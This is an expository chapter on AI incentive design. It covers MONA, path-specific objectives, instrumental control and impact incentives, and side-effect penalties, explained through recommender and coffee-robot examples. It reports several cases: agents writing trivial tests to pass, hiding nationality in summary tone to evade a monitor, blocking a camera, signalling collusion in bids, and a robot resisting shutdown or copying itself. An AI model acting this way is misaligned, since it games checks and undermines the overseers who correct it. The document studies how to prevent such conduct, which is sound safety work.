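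Designers may not know which variables an agent could exploit. With myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), they don't have to list them, because the method removes the agent's incentive to influence anything beyond the current step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want.

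An ordinary reinforcement learning agent in state s learns to choose the action with the highest sum of present and expected later rewards. A MONA agent learns to maximise only

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward for action a. The second is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

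In the ordinary agent's diagram, a path runs from its present action through each later state to a later reward. In MONA's diagram, the only utility variables are the present reward and the present approval, and no later state affects either. By the graphical criterion, the agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for instance by making a bad action look promising.

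Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they were thorough. After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training wrote the same easy test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

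In the second environment, Gemini summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct answer, while whether income exceeded expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

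Neither agent triggered the monitor, and the ordinary agent scored higher than the MONA agent, which scored about 0.4. To see whether nationality affected the decisions, Farquhar and colleagues changed only that detail in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English instead of Welsh.

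The monitor had little effect. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the agent gained by mentioning nationality, the ordinary agent still conveyed it only indirectly. They suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that penalties from a monitor teach a model to hide its reasoning. The test with changed nationalities still shows that MONA prevented the unwanted outcome.

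The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted it to push in only one box, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. In a further test, MONA training removed the camera-blocking strategy from an agent that had already learned it.

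#### The cost of relying on approval

A MONA agent can learn long-term plans only if the overseer recognises their value. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval perfectly measures future prospects, MONA finds an optimal policy. If the approval is based on how well an expert would do from the next state onwards, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But it may miss strategies that people cannot appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025. They intended it for much more capable systems whose plans people might be unable to evaluate.

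The overseer must also not base approval on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and approval depended on the quality of that decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the causal diagram now had a path from the summary through the frozen copy's decision to the approval. Approval based on predicted results can also create a problem. Farquhar and colleagues describe an overseer who uses a prediction market, in which traders bet on how well the agent will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high reward and bet accordingly, without telling the overseer why.

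MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep steps short enough for people to evaluate accurately.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the diagram contains every relevant arrow. For example, the designers of a recommender might assume that its model of the user is frozen when another team retrains it every month. Their diagram would then omit a path through the user's later opinions that exists in the real system.

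A design rules out intention only if the agent's own causal model also lacks the path. Suppose the score depends only on a frozen model of the user's original opinions, but the recommender wrongly models the score as depending on the user's current opinions. The recommender might then shift those opinions to raise its score, and under Ward and colleagues' definition it would intend to shift them. Further training would tend to correct this mistake if shifting opinions lowered the score, but not if it had no effect.

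Even with an accurate model, a system may not pursue the objective its designers gave it, as when the CoinRun agent ignored the coin. Similarly, a recommender trained on predicted clicks could learn to pursue actual clicks if the two were nearly equal during training. Its learned goal would then have a causal path through users' opinions, even though its training objective has none. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. Their method removes the training incentive for multi-step reward hacking, but it does not guarantee that the agent will never do it.

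A path-specific objective also requires the designers to estimate outcomes under the default. In the click table, they must estimate how many clicks a polarising post would get from a user whose opinion had not shifted, a combination that never occurs in practice. If they estimated more than 5 clicks instead of the true 4, the agent would choose the polarising post. Opinion would still have no ICI, because the estimate would not depend on the agent's action. An inaccurate estimate can therefore lead to the behaviour the designers wanted to avoid, even without the incentive.

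Experiments generally cannot supply the estimate when effects unfold over several steps. Suppose a post affects how long someone keeps browsing, and browsing time affects both her later clicks and her opinions. To score the polarising post, the designers must calculate her clicks using the browsing time that post would cause, and her opinions using the browsing time the neutral post would cause. No experiment can give one person both browsing times at once, but a simulation can because it can run the same setting twice. Farquhar and colleagues, in their work on path-specific objectives, say that designers outside a simulation need further assumptions or approximations.

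### Several decisions and several agents

The graphical criterion covers one decision by one agent. For a series of decisions, path-specific objectives assume a policy for all later decisions, while MONA gives each decision its own objective.

This separation is less clear if designers let a MONA agent look a few steps ahead, which Farquhar and colleagues consider as a compromise with ordinary training. Rewards beyond the agent's horizon do not count directly towards its present decision, but they influence how it learns to act at later steps, and those actions affect the rewards within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less harmful than ordinary training, although they say its effects are hard to predict.

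Checking agents one at a time can miss a goal that they pursue together. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic tries to predict the reward for each action accurately, and the actor tries to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. That action changes the state of the environment, which determines the actual reward.

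Neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to control the state of the environment. The actor affects the state, but its utility is the critic's prediction, which depends directly on the action. The critic's utility depends on the real reward, but in this diagram its predictions do not affect the state. Together, however, they act to maximise the real reward. If we treat them as one agent, a path runs from the action through the state to the reward, and the state can have an ICI.

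Jørgensen and colleagues consider this simpler view justified, and treat the group as a collective agent, if modelling it as a single rational agent successfully predicts its behaviour. They make this criterion precise using a causal abstraction, a simpler causal model that faithfully represents a more detailed one.

The predicted-click design becomes an actor-critic system if the designers keep retraining the click predictor on actual clicks, with the recommender as the actor and the predictor as the critic. The recommender maximises predicted clicks and the predictor is trained to match actual clicks, so together they may act to maximise actual clicks, including by shifting users' opinions. Freezing the predictor prevents this, which is another reason to accept that its model of the user will go out of date.

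There is little experimental evidence on whether MONA helps when several agents interact. Farquhar and colleagues tested it with two agents competing in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. Agents with ordinary training tried such arrangements, sometimes by hiding information in their bids, but they always went back to competing. MONA agents competed too, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

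### Whether instrumental goals can be eliminated

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that people should manage instrumental goals rather than treat them as failures that technical measures can eliminate. He treats an AI system as an artefact whose purpose comes from the people who design, train and use it. He uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity to explain why instrumental goals arise. Certain conditions are necessary if a system is to achieve a given purpose over a long period in a particular environment. The coffee robot, for example, must stay switched on. Fourie adds that behaviour resembling an instrumental goal can also arise by chance from the combination of training, users' requests and the system's surroundings.

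Fourie is right that designers cannot remove every instrumental goal from a useful agent. An agent that acts on the world affects its utility through other variables, any of which could be a means. If designers cut every path from the decision to utility, the agent would have no reason to choose one action over another.

Designers may be able to eliminate a particular instrumental goal by changing the agent's purpose, since a means is necessary only relative to a purpose. For example, rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks changes its purpose so that shifting users' opinions is no longer useful, although it still has to choose posts that people are likely to click. Designers can also change how far ahead the agent looks, as MONA does.

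The coffee robot example shows what a designer can achieve by removing one instrumental goal. As before, coffee adds 10 to the robot's utility, while running the machine and resisting shutdown each subtract 1. Suppose someone is trying to switch the robot off, and it can also build a copy of itself that will fetch the coffee, for a total loss of 3 utility. The designers use a path-specific objective in which whether the robot is on or off is delicate and the default is not to resist, so the calculation assumes that the robot will be off.

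| Plan | Ordinary utility | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Stand idle | 0 | 0 |
| Run the machine without resisting | −1 | −1 |
| Run the machine and resist | 8 | −2 |
| Build a copy | 7 | 7 |

With its ordinary utility, the robot has an instrumental goal of resisting shutdown. With the path-specific objective, it no longer has this goal, but it now builds a copy of itself, which can get the coffee even if the original is switched off. The designers can treat the copy as delicate too, with no copy as the default, but only if they have thought of the copy and included it in their diagram. The robot's best plan is then to stand idle, and nobody gets any coffee until the person stops trying to switch it off.

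## Harm that remains when the incentive is gone

An agent can produce an effect every time it acts, even if it has no use for that effect. Bob gained nothing from the loss of Alice's car, but she lost it whenever the garage burned. The user's opinion is like the car under a path-specific objective, which scores the recommender as if its posts did not affect that opinion. This removes the recommender's incentive to change the opinion without giving it an incentive to avoid changing it.

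In the earlier click table, a polarising post got 4 clicks from a user whose opinion had not shifted. Suppose it gets 6 instead, because people find it entertaining even when it does not persuade them. The other three numbers stay the same.

| Post | Opinion unchanged | Opinion shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 7 |
| Polarising | 6 | 8 |

The neutral post is again the default, so the objective compares the posts in the column for an unchanged opinion. The polarising post now scores 6 there instead of 4, which beats the neutral post's 5. The recommender therefore shows the polarising post, and the user's opinion shifts. This shift is a by-product, because opinion has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) and the recommender does not intend to change it. But the user sees the same post, and ends up with the same opinion, as if the designers had rewarded actual clicks. Carey (2024),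 in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes this possibility for video recommendations: the persuasive videos may be ones that a user would click on even before her preferences changed. The doctrine of double effect also requires the foreseen harm to be proportionate, but a path-specific objective includes no such condition.

### When removing the incentive changes the choice

A recommender that maximises actual clicks shows the polarising post under both versions of the table, because the post gets 8 clicks and the alternative gets 5. Under the original numbers, it does so only because the post shifts opinions. Under the new numbers, it would show the post even without the shift, which adds 2 clicks. The ICI does not distinguish these cases, because it does not depend on how far clicks fall without the shift.

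Ward and colleagues' definition does not distinguish the two versions either. If the shift were guaranteed, the neutral post would get 7 clicks in both, still fewer than the polarising post's 8. Under this definition, the agent therefore does not intend to shift opinions in either version, although with the original numbers the polarising post would have got fewer clicks than the neutral one without the shift.

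Carey's thesis adds a test that works the other way round. Ward and colleagues give the alternative policy the outcome that the agent's policy would have produced. Carey instead takes the agent's influence away, and asks whether its policy would then do as badly as the alternative. If the agent follows π, and π is better than an alternative π̂, there is *subtractive intent* to influence X when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{X_{\hat\pi}}] \; \leq \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U]$$

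As before, a smallest-set rule applies if several variables are involved. Without its effect on opinion, the polarising post gets 4 clicks under the original numbers, fewer than the neutral post's 5, so there is subtractive intent. Under the new numbers it gets 6, so there is no subtractive intent.

The path-specific objective compares these same figures. When the agent has two options and the one it did not choose is the default, the left side of the inequality is the path-specific score of the agent's choice and the right side is the score of the default. Apart from ties, the objective therefore reverses a choice exactly when the agent had subtractive intent to influence the protected variable. If the influence benefited the agent but did not determine its choice, the objective removes the ICI without changing the behaviour.

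### How easily an indifferent agent disturbs the variable

Farquhar and colleagues recognize that their agents might still systematically affect a protected variable, even with no incentive to influence it. They argue that removing the incentive gives safety only if the variable is also "stable", meaning that such an agent's side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling and even being used as a mallet. In software, requiring people to type out a command before deleting their work prevents accidents but not sabotage, while a secret password guards against both. Path-specific objectives suit variables that are fairly safe from accidents but vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

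It is hard to know which variables are stable. One harmful example shows that a variable is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that one is stable. Anything an agent can manipulate will be harmed by some behaviour, so stability is always a matter of degree and of evidence. Farquhar and colleagues consider stability a reasonable assumption for a reward function on an isolated machine. They suggest that political beliefs may be stable too, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them. But they also imagine a user for whom the most interesting content, given her present view of the world, is the content that would radicalise her. The new click table is an example of this.

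An indifferent agent does not choose its actions at random, though the puzzle box example may suggest that it does. Suppose a recommender has 1,000 posts, one of them polarising. Among users whose opinions have not shifted, the polarising post gets 6 clicks and every other post gets 5 or fewer. A recommender that chose at random would shift the opinion of one user in a thousand. The path-specific recommender shows the polarising post to everyone, so a trial with random behaviour would have wrongly suggested that opinions were safe.

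Farquhar and colleagues connect this problem to *Counterfactual control incentives*, in which Stuart Armstrong and Gorman respond to the proposal to reward predicted clicks. If a delicate variable carries information about utility, an agent may systematically influence it even without an incentive to do so. In the example, one post produces both a high score and a shifted opinion, so the two occur together even though the shift adds nothing to the score.

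The simulated recommender in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment had a mild form of the same problem. Its users' preferences drifted faster when they saw one topic repeatedly. An accurate recommender keeps showing people their favourite topics, so accuracy itself made preferences drift. The experiment also included a method from David Krueger and colleagues, which keeps moving recommenders between groups of users so that each recommender benefits less from changes it has caused. At first the moves slowed learning and preferences drifted less, but later the moves made the recommenders more accurate and preferences drifted more.

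The frozen model of the user, the frozen reward function and decoupled approval depend just as much on stability. Farquhar and colleagues point out that earlier work had not acknowledged this assumption.

### Impact incentives

Designers can infer little about what will happen to a variable from the absence of an ICI, so they need another concept for an agent's effects. Carey's thesis provides one, the *impact incentive*. Carey and colleagues included it in the June 2025 version of their paper, retitled *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, to cover what an agent will affect "intentionally or otherwise".

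An impact needs something to compare with, so the definition starts from a baseline policy π̄. It also needs a measure δ of the distance between two values of X, and a threshold c. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy π satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(X_{\pi},\, X_{\bar\pi})\big] > c$$

The comparison takes the value of X under each policy in the same setting, measures the distance, and averages over settings. (The definition printed in the thesis limits X to variables that the decision cannot affect. This must be a slip, since the impact on such variables is always zero.)

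In Bob's case, the baseline is leaving the garage alone, and the distance is 1 if a variable's value differs from its baseline value and 0 otherwise. His only optimal policy is to burn the garage.

| Variable | Average distance from the baseline | ICI? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.9 | Yes |
| Payment | 0.72 | Yes |
| Alice's car | 0.9 | No |
| Insurer's honesty | 0 | No |

With a threshold of 0.5, there is an impact incentive on the fire, the payment and the car, so the measure does not distinguish the means from the by-product.

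The contrast is sharper for the recommender with a path-specific objective, which has no ICI on the user's opinion under either set of click numbers. Under the original numbers, it shows the neutral post, so its distance from a neutral baseline is 0 and it has no impact incentive. Under the new numbers, it always shifts the user's opinion, so the distance is 1 and it has an impact incentive.

The graphical criterion is also different. A diagram admits an impact incentive on X exactly when X and some utility variable both lie downstream of the decision D. They may lie on separate branches, as the car and the insurance payment partly do. The proof has two halves:

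- If X is not downstream of D, it has the same value under every policy. If no utility variable is downstream of D, every policy is optimal, including the baseline itself, which is at distance 0 from itself. Neither case allows an impact incentive.
- If both are downstream, the copying model used for the ICI works again, with the value of D copied to X as well as to utility. The optimal choice makes X = 1, and a baseline of D = 0 makes X = 0.

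The criterion rarely rules out an impact incentive on a variable that a designer is worried about. If an agent has something to gain from its decision, a utility variable lies downstream of that decision, and the criterion then flags every other variable the decision can affect. Redesigning the score cannot help, because no choice of score removes the arrow from posts to opinions. To find out whether an impact incentive is actually present, designers have to estimate what the optimal policy will do.

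Carey and colleagues describe impact incentives as covering every ICI along with predictable side effects. This is right for diagrams, since a path from D through X to utility puts both X and utility downstream of D, but it can fail in a particular model. Suppose a recommender has only two posts, which pull users to opposite sides of a dispute. Each post gets 8 clicks from users on its own side and 4 from users on the other. There is an ICI on opinion, because clicks fall to 4 if the user holds the opinion that the other post would have produced. But every policy available to the recommender is optimal, so any baseline the designer picks is also an optimal policy. It has no impact relative to itself, so there is no impact incentive on opinion. The effect on opinion appears only if the designer can compare the two posts with something else, such as a neutral post that gets fewer clicks.

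#### The same learner drawn in two ways

Impact incentives have an advantage when it is unclear what counts as part of the agent. Carey credits AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning, a method in which a system estimates the total reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. A modeller can treat the whole system as an agent whose objective is reward. Its action affects the next state of the environment, which affects the reward, so the diagram admits an ICI on the next state.

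The modeller can instead treat only the part that picks the action as the agent. The agent's utility is then the estimate, which depends on the present state and the action. The next state no longer lies on any path to utility, so the action's effect on it counts as a side effect. Yet the machine is the same, and any harm it does to the next state is optimised for reward just as closely as before. The next state and the agent's utility are downstream of the action in both diagrams, so both diagrams admit an impact incentive.

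### Paying the agent to leave things alone

A designer who can't rely on stability can subtract a penalty from the agent's utility for its impact on X:

$$U - \lambda\,\delta(X_{\pi},\, X_{\bar\pi})$$

The number λ is the penalty per unit of impact, and an opinion shift in the new click table counts as one unit. With the path-specific score, the polarising post gets 6 − λ and the neutral post 5, so any λ above 1 makes the neutral post the better choice again. With actual clicks, the polarising post gets 8 − λ and λ has to exceed 3, because the penalty must also cancel the 2 clicks that the shift brings in.

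The penalty is difficult to set. The agent ignores it if it is too low and does almost nothing if it is too high. The penalty also applies to every change in X, good or bad. Suppose a third post gets 7 clicks and changes the user's opinion by teaching her something true. With a penalty of 3, the post scores 4, and the recommender withholds it. Carey notes that designers may want users to keep discovering new interests, and a path-specific objective permits this.

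Because the penalty depends on X, it also restores the path from the decision through X to utility that the path-specific objective removed. Carey observes that penalising an impact on a variable therefore creates an ICI on it. In the click example with a penalty of 2, the recommender shows the neutral post and gets a utility of 5. If the user's opinion shifted as it would have under the polarising post, the recommender's utility would be 5 − 2 = 3, so there is an ICI on opinion. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the recommender also intends the opinion to stay as it is, because the polarising post would give a utility of 6 if the opinion were guaranteed not to change.

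An agent that aims at an unchanged opinion sounds harmless, but opinions also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent.

### Interference

Suppose a user is reading about a political question elsewhere and is about to change her mind. If the recommender shows its usual neutral post, it gets 5 clicks and she changes her mind. If it shows a distracting post, it gets 4 clicks and she doesn't finish what she was reading. The penalty for an opinion change is 2.

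| Opinion compared with | Neutral post | Distracting post | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opinion she started with | 5 − 2 = 3 | 4 | Distracting |
| The opinion she would have had if the recommender had shown only inert posts | 5 | 4 − 2 = 2 | Neutral |

Interference means preventing a change that the agent did not cause. The recommender has an incentive to interfere here because the designers used the user's starting opinion as the baseline, so it is penalized when she changes her mind, even though it did not cause the change. An *inaction baseline*, the value X would have had if the agent had done nothing, removes this incentive. The user would have changed her mind anyway, so the recommender is not penalized when she does, and preventing the change now counts as an impact.

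Designers sometimes want a recommender to interfere with how users' opinions develop. Carey imagines a case where politically motivated creators are drawing users into extremism, and the designers want the recommender to counter this by suppressing such content. Penalizing drift from users' starting opinions would make it do so. But this requires the designers to specify how opinions should develop, and one reason for calling opinions delicate was that nobody could be trusted to specify that.

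### Offsetting

An inaction baseline can create a different incentive. Suppose a tutoring system scores 10 points if a user passes a quiz about a false rumour she believes. It teaches her the truth and she passes. Had the system done nothing, she would still believe the rumour, so her true belief counts as an impact, with a penalty of 2 points. The system can avoid the penalty by persuading her of the rumour again after the quiz, which lowers its score by 1 point. It then scores 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 10 − 2 = 8 if it leaves her believing the truth.

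Offsetting means undoing an effect to get back to the baseline. A *stepwise inaction baseline* prevents it here by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Teaching her the truth incurs a penalty of 2 immediately. After the quiz, doing nothing would leave her with a true belief, so restoring the rumour would count as a new impact and incur another penalty of 2. Teaching her and then restoring the rumour earns 10 − 2 − 1 − 2 = 5, so the system leaves her alone.

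The simplest stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. A post might change nobody's mind today but start an argument that shifts opinions next week. On the day of the post, opinions are the same as if the system had done nothing. By next week the argument is under way, so opinions shift whether or not the system acts that day, and the system is never penalized for the shift. Designers can fix this by simulating the later effects of each action and of doing nothing, and penalizing the difference at the time of the action.

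A stepwise baseline also penalises an agent for preventing harm it has already set in motion. If the agent posts something by mistake, a correction might prevent an argument, but it incurs a penalty because it departs from doing nothing. The same penalty discourages the agent from restoring a rumour it was asked to dispel. To let the agent repair its own damage without encouraging it to undo its task, designers need a way to distinguish the task's intended effects from its side effects.

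### Penalties that do not name a variable

The methods described so far require designers to decide which variable to protect. Three proposals from 2018 to 2020 avoided this decision by penalising changes in what the agent could still do.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. Let R(s; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state s to state y, from 0 for impossible to 1. If s is the actual state and s′ the baseline state, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all N states:

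$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\big)$$

If a world has two states, the user's original opinion and the shifted one, and nobody can reverse a shift, then both states are reachable from the original opinion but only the shifted one is reachable after a shift. The penalty for a shift is therefore (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If the recommender could easily shift the user back, the penalty would be close to 0, even if it never did so.

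Krakovna and colleagues tested baselines in small gridworlds, some with a conveyor belt. In one, a person at the end of the belt was waiting for a dish of sushi, and an agent with a starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt so the person couldn't eat it. In another, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, and with an ordinary inaction baseline it then put the vase back on the belt. Relative reachability with a stepwise baseline avoided both behaviors.

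*Attainable utility preservation*, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaces states with a set of n auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could achieve goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues found in gridworlds that even randomly generated auxiliary goals produced cautious behaviour.

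The coffee robot, which can resist shutdown or build a copy of itself, shows why gains matter. Suppose λ is 1 and there is one auxiliary goal, from which the robot could earn 10 while switched on and nothing while switched off. The first row of the table gives the robot's utilities from the earlier example.

| Penalty | Stand idle | Resist | Build a copy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 7 | Resist |
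| Any change in ability, compared with doing nothing | 0 | −2 | 7 | Build a copy |
| Only losses of ability, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 8 | 7 | Resist |
| Any change in ability, compared with the start | −10 | 8 | −3 | Resist |

If the robot does nothing, it will be off and unable to do anything else, so resisting shutdown counts as a large gain in ability. A penalty on losses alone does not count this gain. Comparing the robot with its state at the start is worse, because it penalizes the robot for letting itself be switched off. The second penalty does not apply to the copy because the copy only fetches coffee and does not help with the auxiliary goal. With more auxiliary goals, the penalty might apply.

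In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues turned the penalty into a bonus for keeping possible *future tasks* achievable. Without a baseline, the bonus gave the agent a reason to interfere with anyone who might make those tasks harder. They therefore counted a task only as far as it would also have been achievable under a baseline policy. If Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do task i from state s, then in a deterministic world the agent gets credit for

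$$\min\big(V_i(s),\, V_i(s')\big) = V_i(s') - \max\big(V_i(s') - V_i(s),\, 0\big)$$

If the baseline state s′ is the state that would result from the agent doing nothing from the start, the agent cannot affect it. Maximising the bonus is then equivalent to minimising a loss of the same form as relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues proved that the filtered bonus creates no interference incentive in deterministic worlds. In their gridworlds, it also prevented side effects better than a penalty on irreversible actions.

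### Measuring the impact on people

Outside a gridworld, designers cannot observe the opinion a user would have had if the recommender had done nothing. Carey suggests comparing distributions of opinions instead of individual users' opinions. In an experiment, the designers would show some users inert posts and others the recommender's choices. They would then penalise the difference between the two groups' distributions of opinions, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

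The substitute can miss large changes in individual users' opinions. Suppose half the users start on each side of a dispute and the recommender moves every user to the other side. The distribution of opinions is the same as before, so the divergence is 0.

Designers could also predict how far each post will shift opinions and subtract a penalty based on that prediction from the recommender's score. In the click table, a penalty of 2 would lower the polarising post's path-specific score to 6 − 2 = 4, and the recommender would choose the neutral post. The penalty depends on the post, not on the user's actual later opinion, so no path to the score runs through that opinion and the recommender has no ICI on it.

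Part of this gain comes only from how the designers draw the diagram, as it did for the Q-learner. For a single choice, an accurate predicted penalty ranks the posts exactly as a penalty for the real expected impact would. Over several steps the two differ, because once the tutoring system has received the predicted penalty for teaching the truth, it can't reduce that penalty by restoring the rumour. The recommender likewise gains nothing by tampering with a survey of users' opinions, which it might do if the penalty depended on the survey. But the designers now depend on the predictor, and a recommender that searches thousands of posts will tend to find the ones whose effects the predictor underestimates.
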